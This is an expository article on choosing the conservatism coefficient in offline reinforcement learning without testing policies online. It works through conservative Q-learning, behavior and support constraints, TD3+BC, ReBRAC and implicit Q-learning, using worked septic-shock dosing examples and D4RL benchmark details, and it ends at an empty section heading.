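# Choosing the conservatism coefficient in offline reinforcement learning without testing policies in the environment

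## Offline reinforcement learning and the problem of choosing its settings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trying actions, observing the results, and adjusting its behavior to collect more reward. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the program can't try actions and must learn a better way of deciding from a fixed log of someone else's decisions and their results. This approach appeals to people in medicine, robotics and driving, where a half-trained program can do harm and each trial is expensive.

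Nearly every offline method has a conservatism coefficient, a number that sets how strongly the method penalizes or forbids departing from the logged behavior. If it is too low, the program acts on unfounded guesses about actions that nobody took, and if it is too high, the program copies the log, including its mistakes. The best value varies with the task and the log, and finding it by running several candidates and keeping the best requires the trials that offline learning is meant to avoid. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, listed the adjustment of conservatism among the field's open problems. A hospital study, *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025), still reported that results are sensitive to such settings, that policies often do well in development and then fail in use,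 and that there is no standard procedure for choosing the settings.

### The vocabulary, in one case

Patients in septic shock have dangerously low blood pressure because of an infection, and doctors must decide when to give vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, discusses the OVISS study, in which Kalitmouttou and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement learning model to time the first dose. The study included more than 14,000 patients and projected that there would have been far fewer deaths if the model had guided treatment (odds ratio 0.81).

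In a simplified version of the problem, the patient is in some *state* every hour, described by blood pressure, laboratory values and the drugs already running. The doctor takes an *action*, such as choosing one of ten dose levels, including zero. The *reward* is 1 when the patient leaves the hospital alive and 0 at every other moment. The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on, with a reward t hours ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the *discount factor*. Leaving the hospital alive 48 hours from now adds 0.62 to the return if γ = 0.99, but only 0.09 if γ = 0.95. The choice of γ matters clinically because low values favor quick physiological improvement over survival.

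A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *behavior policy* is the one that produced the log, here the combined habits of all the doctors who treated these patients. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Nobody knows it exactly, so programs learn an estimate called the *critic*, which is usually a neural network. With an accurate Q-function for the best policy, choosing a treatment would only require picking the dose with the highest value in each state.

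### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed log

Q-learning trains the critic on single steps of the log. Each step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and the algorithm moves its estimate toward a target:

Q(s, a) → r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Everything in this formula comes from the log except a′. The maximum is taken over all ten doses, including doses that no doctor ever gave to such a patient. The network extrapolates the values of these out-of-distribution actions from cases that may have little in common with this one, and no training example corrects the errors.

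The critic's errors go in both directions, but taking the maximum tends to select overestimates. If the ten doses have the same true value and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 0.15 on average. This excess enters the target for the previous hour, where taking another maximum adds more. After 48 such steps with γ = 0.99, the excess is about 5.7, even though no return can exceed 1. Real critics' errors are less tidy, but the mechanism is the same. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, expressed it as an inequality in which the error at one round of training is at most that round's new error plus γ times the largest expected error at the next state.

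A program that can act in its environment can correct its own overestimates. When it tries an overrated dose, the result is worse than predicted and the critic's estimate comes down. A program that learns from a fixed log can't try the dose, so it misses this correction. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, isolated this effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two copies of the same algorithm at the same time on the same data, but only the first copy's actions produced the data. The second copy did worse in every trial. In another run, they gave the algorithm a million steps from a trained expert. It soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

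Kumar and colleagues trained on expert logs of various sizes from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and found that more data did not help, since every size gave negative returns and enormous positive value estimates. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the typical learning curve as "unlearning", in which the return first improves and then falls sharply.

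However, Levine and colleagues point out that ordinary algorithms do reasonably well on some logs. If the behavior policy picked actions uniformly at random, the log contains every action, so the algorithm doesn't have to extrapolate to unseen ones. The amount of conservatism a method needs therefore depends partly on the log.

### Three families of remedy

*Value penalties* lower the critic's estimates for actions outside the data. The best-known such method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), does this by adding a term with weight α to the training objective. *Behavior constraints* penalize or cap the difference between the learned policy's action probabilities and those of the behavior policy, so their coefficient is the weight of the penalty or the size of the cap. *Support constraints* allow any action that the behavior policy takes with at least some small probability ε and forbid the rest.

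Each family of methods therefore has a parameter to set. Kumar and colleagues describe ε as a "single lever" that trades one kind of error for another. Lowering it allows actions that the data support poorly, while raising it may exclude the best policy. Their error bound has a term for each error, but the second term is defined using the optimal Q-function, which is what the method is trying to learn. The bound explains why a good intermediate value exists, but a hospital could not use it to find that value.

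A method's settings strongly affect its results. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten offline and imitation methods on 114 datasets. In 92% of the pairings of method and dataset, results varied more between settings than between runs of the same setting with different random seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so the large losses come from bad settings rather than from missing the exact optimum. These figures cover learning rates and network sizes as well as conservatism.

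### Why held-out data does not settle the matter

In most of machine learning, developers routinely choose settings by testing models on data held out from training. For example, a model might predict from the first day's records whether a patient will survive. The developers set aside a fifth of the patients, train the model on the rest with ten different settings, and count each version's errors on the held-out patients. They can measure these errors directly because the records show whether each patient survived.

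The same method fails for a treatment policy, because doctors also treated the fifth of patients held out for testing. When the learned policy would have given a different dose, the record does not show what would have happened under that dose. Levine and colleagues call questions about what would have happened under other decisions "counterfactual queries". The problem grows quickly with the number of decisions. If a policy agrees with the doctors on 90% of hourly choices, independently from hour to hour, it agrees with them through all 48 hours for only 0.6% of patients, or about 90 of 14,000 records. A policy that differs more from the doctors would match even fewer.

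*Off-policy evaluation* (OPE) estimates a policy's return from data that a different policy collected. One approach reweights the logged decisions according to how likely the new policy was to make them. *Smart Imitator*, a study of treatment policies for sepsis and diabetes, uses a version of this. Another approach, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), trains a new critic for the finished policy on the logged data. Neither method can supply information missing from the log. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2017 advertising competition in which reweighted estimates were so noisy, despite an unprecedentedly large dataset, that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

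The alternative is *online evaluation*, which means running the policy in the real environment, or in a simulator of it, and measuring its reward. This takes minutes for a simulated robot but requires a clinical trial for a vasopressin policy.

### Selecting from candidates, and how to score a selection

To choose a coefficient, it is enough to know which of the trained policies is best, without knowing the value of each. *Offline policy selection* is this narrower task of picking one policy from a set of trained candidates using only logged data. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) laid out the workflow that later studies commonly follow, including *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), on bus control. Researchers train policies with several settings, compute a summary number for each policy from the log, and run the k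 policies with the highest numbers in the real environment.

*Spearman's rank correlation* and *regret at k* measure how well such a ranking worked. Rank correlation is the correlation between the ranks of the estimated returns and the ranks of the actual returns. It is 1 when the two orders agree, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Regret at k is the return lost by using the best of the k top-ranked policies instead of the best candidate.

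Suppose a hospital trains five policies that differ only in the weight of a behavior constraint, and return is the share of patients who survive. The numbers are invented, but it follows from the previous pages that the least conservative policy has the most inflated estimated return.

| Policy | Coefficient | Estimated return | Estimated rank | Actual return | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
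| A | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.55 | 5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.78 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.82 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 0.76 | 4 | 0.74 | 3 |
| E | 20 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.70 | 4 |

The differences in rank are 4, 0, 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 22. For n policies without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. Regret at 1 is 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27, a serious loss for the patients. Despite the low correlation, the ranking is useful to a hospital that can try more than one policy. Trying two would find B, with a regret of 0.04, and trying three would find C, with no regret. The low correlation is almost entirely due to the large overestimate of policy A, and without A the rank correlation of the other four is 0.8. An error that raised all five estimates by the same amount would not have affected the ranking, since the order would stay the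 same.

Regret compares the chosen policy only with the best candidate, so it can be low even when all the candidates are poor. If the hospital had trained only A and E, a perfect selector would have zero regret but choose a policy that saves 70% of patients, when 82% was possible. Paine and colleagues therefore separate selection from *tuning*, which also includes searching for settings worth training.

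Studies also differ in how many real trials they allow. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four variants. In the strictest, one policy is deployed and never changes. The second allows a limited number of online evaluations before deployment, the third allows a choice between policies after deployment, and the fourth allows further training on new data. According to the paper, many published studies belong to the second variant without saying so.

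### D4RL and its scale

Computing regret requires the actual return of every candidate policy, including those no one would want to deploy. Research on selection therefore mostly uses simulators. The most widely used collection of tasks is D4RL, which Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator for scoring the trained policy. The tasks include robot locomotion (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d), mazes, a robotic hand, a kitchen robot, traffic control and driving, but most later papers omit traffic control and driving.

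Each dataset's name indicates how its data was collected. For the running robots, "random" data comes from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" contains all the data collected while training the medium policy, and "medium-expert" mixes expert data with weaker data in equal parts. The collection is useful for studying conservatism because it includes logs of very different quality and breadth for the same robot.

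Scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135, so a policy with a return of 6,000 has a normalized score of 50.6. Scores above 100 are possible. A ten-point difference in one domain is not equivalent to ten points in another, because the definition of "expert" varies. For the running robots, the expert is an agent trained online. For the simple mazes, it is the hand-written controller that collected the data, and for the kitchen, the expert value is an estimate of the highest possible score. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the score is in effect the percentage of successful attempts.

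Fu and colleagues foresaw that researchers would be tempted to tune their methods in the simulator. They assigned some tasks to tuning and others to final evaluation, because extensive online evaluation is impractical in real applications and makes results look better than they would be in use.

D4RL's original code no longer has active maintainers, and Omi and colleagues instead used Minari, a newer library that rebuilds many of the same datasets. They also used the average return of the logged data as their own upper reference point for scores. A policy that only matches this average reaches the upper reference point on their scale but may score 40 on D4RL's.

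## How the penalty in conservative Q-learning works

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL) in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Its penalty takes about 20 lines of code to add to an existing algorithm. They proved that a large enough penalty weight α keeps the critic from overestimating the value of the learned policy. But the threshold depends on quantities that a user can't compute, and an α above it may still produce a poor policy.

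### The objective

Training proceeds in rounds. Each logged step supplies a target as in ordinary Q-learning, except that the next action comes from the policy π under training. The new Q-function is the one that minimizes

α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_log[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_log[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

E_log and E_μ are both averages over the states in the log. E_log uses the logged actions, and E_μ uses actions drawn from a distribution μ, which is usually the current policy or something close to it. The last term is the squared Bellman error, which ordinary Q-learning minimizes on its own. The bracket is the critic's average value for μ's actions minus its average value for the logged ones. Minimizing it pushes the values of μ's actions down and those of the logged actions up, and α sets how much Bellman error is acceptable in exchange.

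A simpler version leaves out the second average. With a large enough α, it underestimates the value of every action in every logged state. This is more conservative than necessary, because only the average value of the policy's own actions matters. On D4RL's medium dataset for Hopper, Kumar and colleagues found that the simpler version's value estimates averaged 157 below the policy's actual return. With both averages, the shortfall was 7, and the policy's return rose from 1,028 to 1,866.

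If the critic is a table with a separate cell for each state and action, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the exact effect of the penalty:

Q(s, a) = target − α · (μ(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1)

Here β(a|s) is action a's share of the logged decisions in state s. If μ takes an action half the time and that action makes up 5% of the logged decisions, its estimate falls by 9α. The estimate stays the same for an action that is equally common in the log and under μ, and rises for one that is more common in the log. The critic can therefore overestimate an action that is common in the log even when it underestimates the average value of the policy's actions.

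The usual version of CQL picks μ automatically. It takes the distribution that maximizes the critic's average value plus a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q), and the objective becomes

α · E_log[log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_log)] + ½ · E_log[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

where a_log is the logged action. The log-sum-exp term is a soft maximum. For two actions worth 1 and 10 it is 10.0001, so the penalty falls almost entirely on the higher estimate. For values of 1.0 and 1.5 it is 1.97, and both actions feel it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the net effect as a penalty on actions that are rare in the log relative to their weight in this soft maximum. When actions are continuous, as in robot control, nobody can add up all of them, so Kumar and colleagues estimated the term at each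 state from ten random actions and ten from the current policy.

### What the theorems guarantee

The central guarantee, Theorem 3.2 in the paper, concerns a tabular critic trained with μ = π. It uses a measure of how far the policy departs from the log in a given state:

D(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1)

Statisticians know this quantity as the chi-squared divergence. It is zero when the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as the log, and it grows quickly when the policy favors rare ones. A policy that always takes an action with a 10% share has D = 9, and one that always takes an action with a 1% share has D = 99. With high probability, in every state of the log,

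estimated value ≤ true value − α · [sum of D(s)] + [sum of C · R_max / ((1 − γ)√n(s))]

Both sums run over the states that the policy goes on to visit, with later states discounted. R_max is the largest possible reward and n(s) is the number of times that state s appears in the log. C is a constant that depends on how variable the rewards and transitions are and on how certain the guarantee has to be. The last term allows for luck in the log, such as a dose that looks good because the few patients who received it happened to do well. The estimate is a true lower bound when the penalty outweighs the luck, which is certain if

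α > C · R_max / (1 − γ) · max over s of 1 / (√n(s) · D(s))

The threshold falls as data accumulate because averages over more records vary less by chance. A hundred times as many visits to every state reduces it to a tenth, and with perfect knowledge of rewards and transitions, any positive α would be enough. The fixed values that Kumar and colleagues used for Atari video games roughly follow this pattern. They set α to 4 for a log with 1% of the available samples and to 1 for a log with 10%. This is a reduction by a factor of 4, compared with 3.2 under the square-root rule.

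CQL does not automatically weaken its penalty as the log grows. The penalty depends on each action's share of the log, not its count, so a 90–10 split among a hundred records has the same effect as a 90–10 split among a million. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) class CQL with the "proximal" methods, which penalize distance from the logged behavior whether or not the data justify that distance. With a fixed coefficient, such methods may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data. An appendix to the CQL paper sketches a variant that divides the penalty by the number of times each action appears, so that the penalty would vanish as the log grows.

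Theorem 3.5 describes the policy that CQL produces. Suppose someone builds a model of the environment by taking the log's frequencies at face value, so that if seven of ten patients improved after a dose, the model gives that dose a 70% chance of success. In the tabular case, the policy with the highest CQL value is the one that maximizes

return in the empirical model − α / (1 − γ) · (average of D over the states the policy visits)

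CQL modifies the critic, but it amounts to a behavior constraint whose weight is proportional to α. At α = 0 the policy depends entirely on the log's averages, and as α grows it approaches the behavior policy.

A further theorem bounds how much worse the learned policy can be than the behavior policy. The bound is a sampling-error term, built from the same kind of constants, minus the learned policy's improvement in the empirical model. This is useful when the main concern is to avoid doing worse than current practice, but it does not compare the policy with the best one available.

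### Why the threshold can't serve as a setting

A hospital would need to know C to use the threshold, and C depends on how variable the true outcomes are. It could substitute a worst-case figure, but such figures are very loose here. With a reward of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor R_max / (1 − γ) is 100, although no patient's return can exceed 1 in the septic shock example. The threshold would be 1.1 × C in a state with 100 records and D = 9, and 11 × C in a state with a single record and the same D. The state with the highest threshold in the log determines the value used for all states.

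To calculate the sampling error, the paper's main text uses the number of visits to a state, while the proof in its appendix uses the number of times each action was taken there, which is smaller. For an action taken on 10% of visits, the appendix's version makes the error 3.2 times as large. Both versions assume that the log contains every action at least once in every state it covers, since the formula otherwise divides by zero. A log of a few thousand patients and ten dose levels would already violate this assumption.

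With neural networks, counts are no longer useful. A patient's state includes exact blood pressure and laboratory values, so hardly any state occurs twice and n(s) is 1 for almost every state, no matter how many patients the log contains. A network shares information between similar states, so one could try to estimate an effective count from its internal features. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022) tried this in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the estimates could be used to distinguish familiar states from unfamiliar ones, but not to reliably distinguish actions in the log from other actions in the same state, which is the distinction that matters most for a conservative method.

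Kumar and colleagues extended their bound to critics that are linear in a fixed set of features. For these critics, α must also offset the error from fitting the true values with those features, which can't be measured without knowing the true values. Their extension to neural networks assumes very small single training steps, under which a network behaves almost like a linear model. They left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 successor to CQL, proves that its method's estimates are lower bounds under the same condition, a "sufficiently large α". The method reduces excess pessimism by estimating the value of a mixture of the learned and behavior policies, but the share of each is another number to choose.

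A bound can be used to choose a coefficient if all of its terms can be computed from the log. For problems with a single decision, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) sets a coefficient in its own estimator by minimizing the sum of a bias term and a variance term, which depend only on the logged data and the policy being trained. CQL's threshold includes terms that cannot be computed from the log.

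Even a hospital that knew the threshold exactly would have only a minimum. The theorem places no upper limit on α, and a critic that valued every treatment at minus one million would satisfy the lower bound perfectly. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) makes the practical complaint that CQL's values are pessimistic but "often too much so", which leads to overly cautious policies. Buckman and colleagues derived a bound that includes the cost of both extremes. In it, a policy's shortfall from the best possible return is at most the sum of two terms:

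- the smallest value, over all policies, of that policy's own shortfall plus (1 + α) times the uncertainty about its value
- (1 − α) times the largest uncertainty about the value of any policy

The α in this bound runs from 0 to 1 and is on a different scale from CQL's. Raising it shrinks the second term and enlarges the first. The second term is usually enormous because the log contains little information about most policies. The best α generally lies between the two extremes, but finding it from the bound would require knowing how good each policy really is.

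### One log, two worlds

A small example shows what information is missing. Suppose there is one state and a single choice between treatments a and b. The log has 100 records. Ninety patients received a, with an average outcome of 1.0, and ten received b, with an average of 1.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the penalty distribution μ give each treatment a probability of one half. The formula for the penalized estimate then gives

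Q(a) = 1.0 − α · (0.5 / 0.9 − 1) = 1.0 + 0.44α

Q(b) = 1.5 − α · (0.5 / 0.1 − 1) = 1.5 − 4α

The two are equal, at 1.05, when α = 0.1125. The policy chooses b when α is lower and a when α is higher.

Two different worlds could have produced this log. In both, the true value of a is 1.0. In the first, b is worth 1.5, as it appears to be from the log. In the second, b is worth only 0.5, and the ten patients who received it were lucky.

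| Coefficient | Chosen treatment | True return if b is worth 1.5 | True return if b is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α below 0.1125 | b | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| α above 0.1125 | a | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two worlds require different values of α, and using the wrong one loses 0.5 in either world. Because both worlds have the same log, any rule that computes α from the log must give the same value in both.

The log gives some evidence about which world is real. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 3, the average of ten has a standard error of 0.95, and an average of 1.5 is about 1.7 times as likely in the first world as in the second. If the two worlds seemed equally likely beforehand, b's expected value is about 1.14 and b is the better choice. But b's expected value falls to about 0.97, making a the better choice, if the second world seemed twice as likely, perhaps because b had done poorly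 in other hospitals. The best choice depends on a judgment made before looking at the log. With 1,000 records of b, the standard error would be under 0.1, which is enough to rule out the second world, but if a's records grew in proportion, the policy would still switch at α = 0.1125.

The switch is abrupt because the example fixes μ. The change is gradual under the objective in Theorem 3.5, where μ changes with the policy. The best policy under that objective chooses b with probability 0.1 + 0.0225/α, up to a maximum of 1. It always chooses b up to α = 0.025, but does so 30% of the time at α = 0.1125 and 10.5% of the time at α = 5. Raising α beyond 0.025 always lowers the true return in the first world and raises it in the second.

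This version also shows that the threshold for α is circular, because D depends on α. The lower bound requires α × D to exceed the allowance for luck, and for a fixed policy, a larger α increases α × D. But a larger α also produces a policy closer to the log, which makes D smaller. In the example, α × D is 0.225 at α = 0.025 but only 0.001 at α = 5. A policy that nearly copies the log incurs almost no penalty, so its estimated value is close to the log's plain average, which may be too high by luck. A large α is then safe mainly because it keeps the policy close to the logged behavior, and the lower bound provides little protection.

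Apart from chance, the same log can also be compatible with different test environments because the environment may change after the data is collected. Hong and colleagues trained CQL on data from a small grid with a goal, walls and lava, where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, and tested it where only 15% did. The lower error rate made the shorter, riskier route worth taking, but with large values of α the policy kept to the longer route, which was more common in the log. More data from the original grid could not have revealed the change.

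*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves a general form of this result for one-state problems, in which pessimistic, neutral and even optimistic rules have nearly the same worst-case regret. In the paper's simulations with two actions, pessimism and optimism were equally likely to be better. As the number of actions grew, pessimism became better in most cases, because it needs the log to cover only one good action well, while optimism needs good data on all the bad ones. This is a reason to prefer some pessimism by default, but it doesn't determine how much.

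### Replacing α with a budget

Kumar and colleagues also introduced a version that adjusts α during training, called CQL-Lagrange after the Lagrange multipliers used in constrained optimization. The user sets a budget τ for the bracketed difference in the log-sum-exp objective, and training solves

min over Q, max over α ≥ 0, of: α · (E_log[log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_log)] − τ) + ½ · E_log[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

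If the difference exceeds τ, α rises and the penalty gets stronger. If the difference is below τ, α falls toward zero and the critic trains almost as in ordinary Q-learning. This lets the penalty respond to the size of the critic's errors, which changes during training and from task to task. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopted the method after constant values of α proved fragile across environments. The CQL paper reports better results with it than with a fixed α of 5, especially in mazes.

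In the two-treatment example, the difference is 0.92 before any penalty. With a budget above 0.92, α stays at zero and the policy chooses b. When the two estimates are equal, the difference is log 2, or 0.69, so the policy chooses b with any budget above 0.69 and a with any budget below it. The right τ is therefore above 0.69 in the first world and below it in the second, and the log isn't enough to determine which applies. The difference can't fall below 0.33, the entropy of the log's action shares, which measures how varied the logged choices are. With a budget smaller than that, α grows without limit. A similar problem may explain why α sometimes climbed into the millions when Kumar and colleagues tried τ = 2.

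"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" uses τ = 10 for the running robots and τ = 5 for the robotic hand and kitchen tasks. These values were chosen without online evaluation, by checking whether the critic's values on the logged data stayed stable or became extreme. This is a legitimate offline test, and it can rule out settings that make training diverge. It would not help with the two treatments, where the critic's values are stable and modest on both sides of 0.69.

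The budget τ limits how much higher the critic can value unlogged actions than logged ones. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes this difference as the scale of overestimation, which is accurate when the critic is wrong to prefer the unlogged actions. If those actions really are better, the difference measures a true advantage, and τ suppresses it just as strongly.

A more elaborate method has the same limitation. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates CQL's α using a second objective, which increases with the estimated values of the policy's actions and decreases with the CQL penalty and with sudden changes in those estimates. Every term is computed from the critic, whose estimate for b before any penalty is 1.5 in both worlds.

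Hong and colleagues postponed the choice of α until deployment. They describe α as an "opaque hyperparameter" that implicitly sets the confidence level of the critic's lower bound. Their method trains one critic for all confidence levels, then shifts between levels during deployment according to how well each level's predictions match the observed rewards. In the grid with lava, the policy became less conservative over ten runs. Those runs provided information missing from the log, but they were also trials in the environment. Buckman and colleagues object to ordinary tuning of α because it requires running each candidate policy, which "is not permitted by the problem setting", although they chose α for their own gridworld experiments by a simple manual search.

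## How behavior constraints and support constraints work

Behavior constraints and support constraints restrict the policy more directly than CQL, which restricts it only through the critic. The two kinds of constraint differ mainly in how they treat actions that are rare in the log.

Suppose that in some state 90% of the logged patients received no drug, 10% received a full dose, and nobody received a half dose. The full dose is worth 1 more than no drug on whatever scale measures the outcome. A common behavior constraint uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single state is

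KL(π, β) = Σ_a π(a|s) · log(π(a|s) / β(a|s))

where β(a|s) is again the action's share of the logged decisions. For a policy that always takes the same action, this reduces to minus the logarithm of that action's share. It is 0.11 for no drug, 2.30 for the full dose and infinite for the half dose. If the penalty has weight w, choosing the full dose over no drug gains 1 in value and costs an extra 2.20w. Among deterministic policies, the full dose is therefore the best choice when w is below about 0.455, and no drug is the best choice when w is above it.

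A support constraint instead allows any action whose probability under the behavior policy is above a threshold, and adds no penalty to allowed actions. A 5% threshold allows the full dose but not the half dose, and a 15% threshold forbids both. Under the 5% threshold, the policy would choose the full dose even if the critic valued it at only 0.01 more than no drug. With a KL weight of 0.455, a difference that small would not affect the choice, which is an advantage of the KL penalty when the difference is just noise.

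### Penalties for departing from the log

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a general framework for comparing such penalties, called behavior regularized actor-critic (BRAC). The actor is a network that chooses actions, and it trains alongside the critic. In BRAC, the actor maximizes

E_log[E_π[Q(s, a)] − α · D(π, β)]

where D is some measure of the difference between the policy's action probabilities and the log's, and α is the conservatism coefficient. In one version of BRAC, the penalty appears only in this formula. In the other, it also enters the critic's target:

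Q(s, a) → r + γ · (Q(s′, a′) − α · D(π, β) in state s′)

Adding the penalty to the critic lowers the value of actions that lead to states where the policy will depart from the log. Suppose one choice in the first hour of a 48-hour stay leads to full doses for the other 47 hours, while another leads to no drug. With the KL divergence, the same 90–10 shares every hour and γ = 0.99, the first choice loses 82α relative to the second. The actor's penalty, which covers only the current hour, would differ by at most 2.20α between the two choices. Wu and his coauthors found that adding the penalty to the critic usually improved results slightly at the best settings, but made them slightly more sensitive to the settings.

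Most versions of BRAC need the log's action probabilities, which nobody knows exactly. Wu and colleagues estimated them by training a second policy to imitate the log. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this step. They started from TD3, an existing algorithm for learning by trial and error, and added a behavior cloning term, which rewards the actor for imitating the logged actions. In the resulting method, TD3+BC, the actor π(s) outputs a single action and maximizes

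E_log[λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²], with λ = α / (average of |Q|)

Dividing by the average size of Q keeps the two terms on comparable scales. If actions run from −1 to 1, the squared difference is at most 4, while the size of Q depends on the rewards. If λ were fixed at 1, the cloning term would hardly matter when values are around 1,000 and would dominate when they are around 0.1. Normalizing keeps the average size of the value term at α, which Fujimoto and Gu set to 2.5. A larger α gives more weight to the critic, so in TD3+BC, unlike BRAC, raising α makes the method less conservative.

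The normalization removes the effect of multiplying every reward by a constant, but not the effect of adding a constant to every reward. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every value and leaves the differences between actions unchanged. If the average value was 100 before, it is now 200, so λ is halved and the cloning term counts twice as much relative to those differences.

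When the logged actions fall into separate groups, the squared penalty can also favor an action that nobody took over one that appears in the log. Choi, Cho and Hong showed in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) that the penalty's average over the log equals the squared distance between the policy's action and the mean logged action, plus a constant that the actor can't change. If no drug is 0 and a full dose is 1, the mean logged dose is 0.1. The average penalty is 0.1 for no drug, 0.25 for the half dose and 0.9 for the full dose. The half dose is the only one of the three that nobody received, yet its penalty is much lower than the full dose's. TD3+BC can therefore steer the policy toward an action whose value the critic has to extrapolate.

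Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended TD3+BC into a method called ReBRAC, which has separate penalties for the actor and the critic. The actor maximizes the normalized value minus β₁ · (π(s) − a)², and the critic's target becomes

r + γ · (Q(s′, a′) − β₂ · (a′ − â′)²)

where a′ is the policy's next action and â′ is the next action in the log. The original BRAC used one coefficient for both penalties. Here β₁ multiplies the penalty instead of the value, so TD3+BC's α of 2.5 corresponds to a β₁ of 0.4.

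The second coefficient, β₂, adds little on average. ReBRAC scored 72.2 across the D4RL running, maze and robotic hand tasks. It scored 71.5 without the critic's penalty and 71.6 with one shared coefficient, tuned again. Without the actor's penalty, the score fell to 11.4. Someone who has to choose settings without trials could therefore set β₂ to zero, but would still have to choose β₁.

### Implicit Q-learning

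Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. IQL has no explicit penalty, because the critic's training never uses the value of an action outside the log. IQL trains a second network, V(s), to estimate how good the better logged actions are in each state, and uses r + γV(s′) as the critic's target.

V(s) is an expectile of the logged actions' values. An average minimizes squared error with equal weight on errors in both directions, while an expectile weights the squared errors by τ for actions worth more than V and by 1 − τ for actions worth less. At τ = 0.5 it is the average, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best logged action. In the example, if giving no drug is worth 0 and giving the full dose is worth 1, V is 0.10 at τ = 0.5, 0.21 at τ = 0.7, 0.50 at τ = 0.9 and 0.92 at τ = 0.99.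 The half dose doesn't affect V at any τ, because no record contains it.

The policy then learns by imitating the logged actions, giving each one a weight of

exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / T)

where T is called the temperature. With a high temperature all actions have similar weights and the policy copies the log. With a low temperature the policy concentrates on the actions with the highest values. Kostrikov and his coauthors report the inverse temperature, 1/T. In the example, the policy gives the full dose 15% of the time when 1/T is 0.5, 69% of the time when it is 3, and over 99.9% of the time when it is 10.

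These weights amount to an implicit KL penalty whose coefficient is the temperature T. Choi and colleagues note that the best policy under such a penalty gives each action a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp((Q − V)/T), where Q − V is the advantage. At T = 0.455, the value at which the best deterministic policy switches, IQL's policy would give the full dose exactly half the time. The expectile τ is closer to a soft support constraint, since raising it lets the critic rely on good actions that are rare in the log.

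IQL therefore replaces one coefficient with two. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.9 and 1/T = 10 for the ant mazes, τ = 0.7 and 1/T = 3 for the running robots, and τ = 0.7 and 1/T = 0.5 for the kitchen and robotic hand. They say the mazes need a higher τ because few or none of the logged routes are close to the best one, so the policy has to join useful parts of different routes. In theory a τ close to 1 is always better, but it makes training harder, so they treated τ as a hyperparameter. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) still calls choosing τ a key challenge without online testing, because the best value often varies with the task and the dataset.

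### Staying within the support

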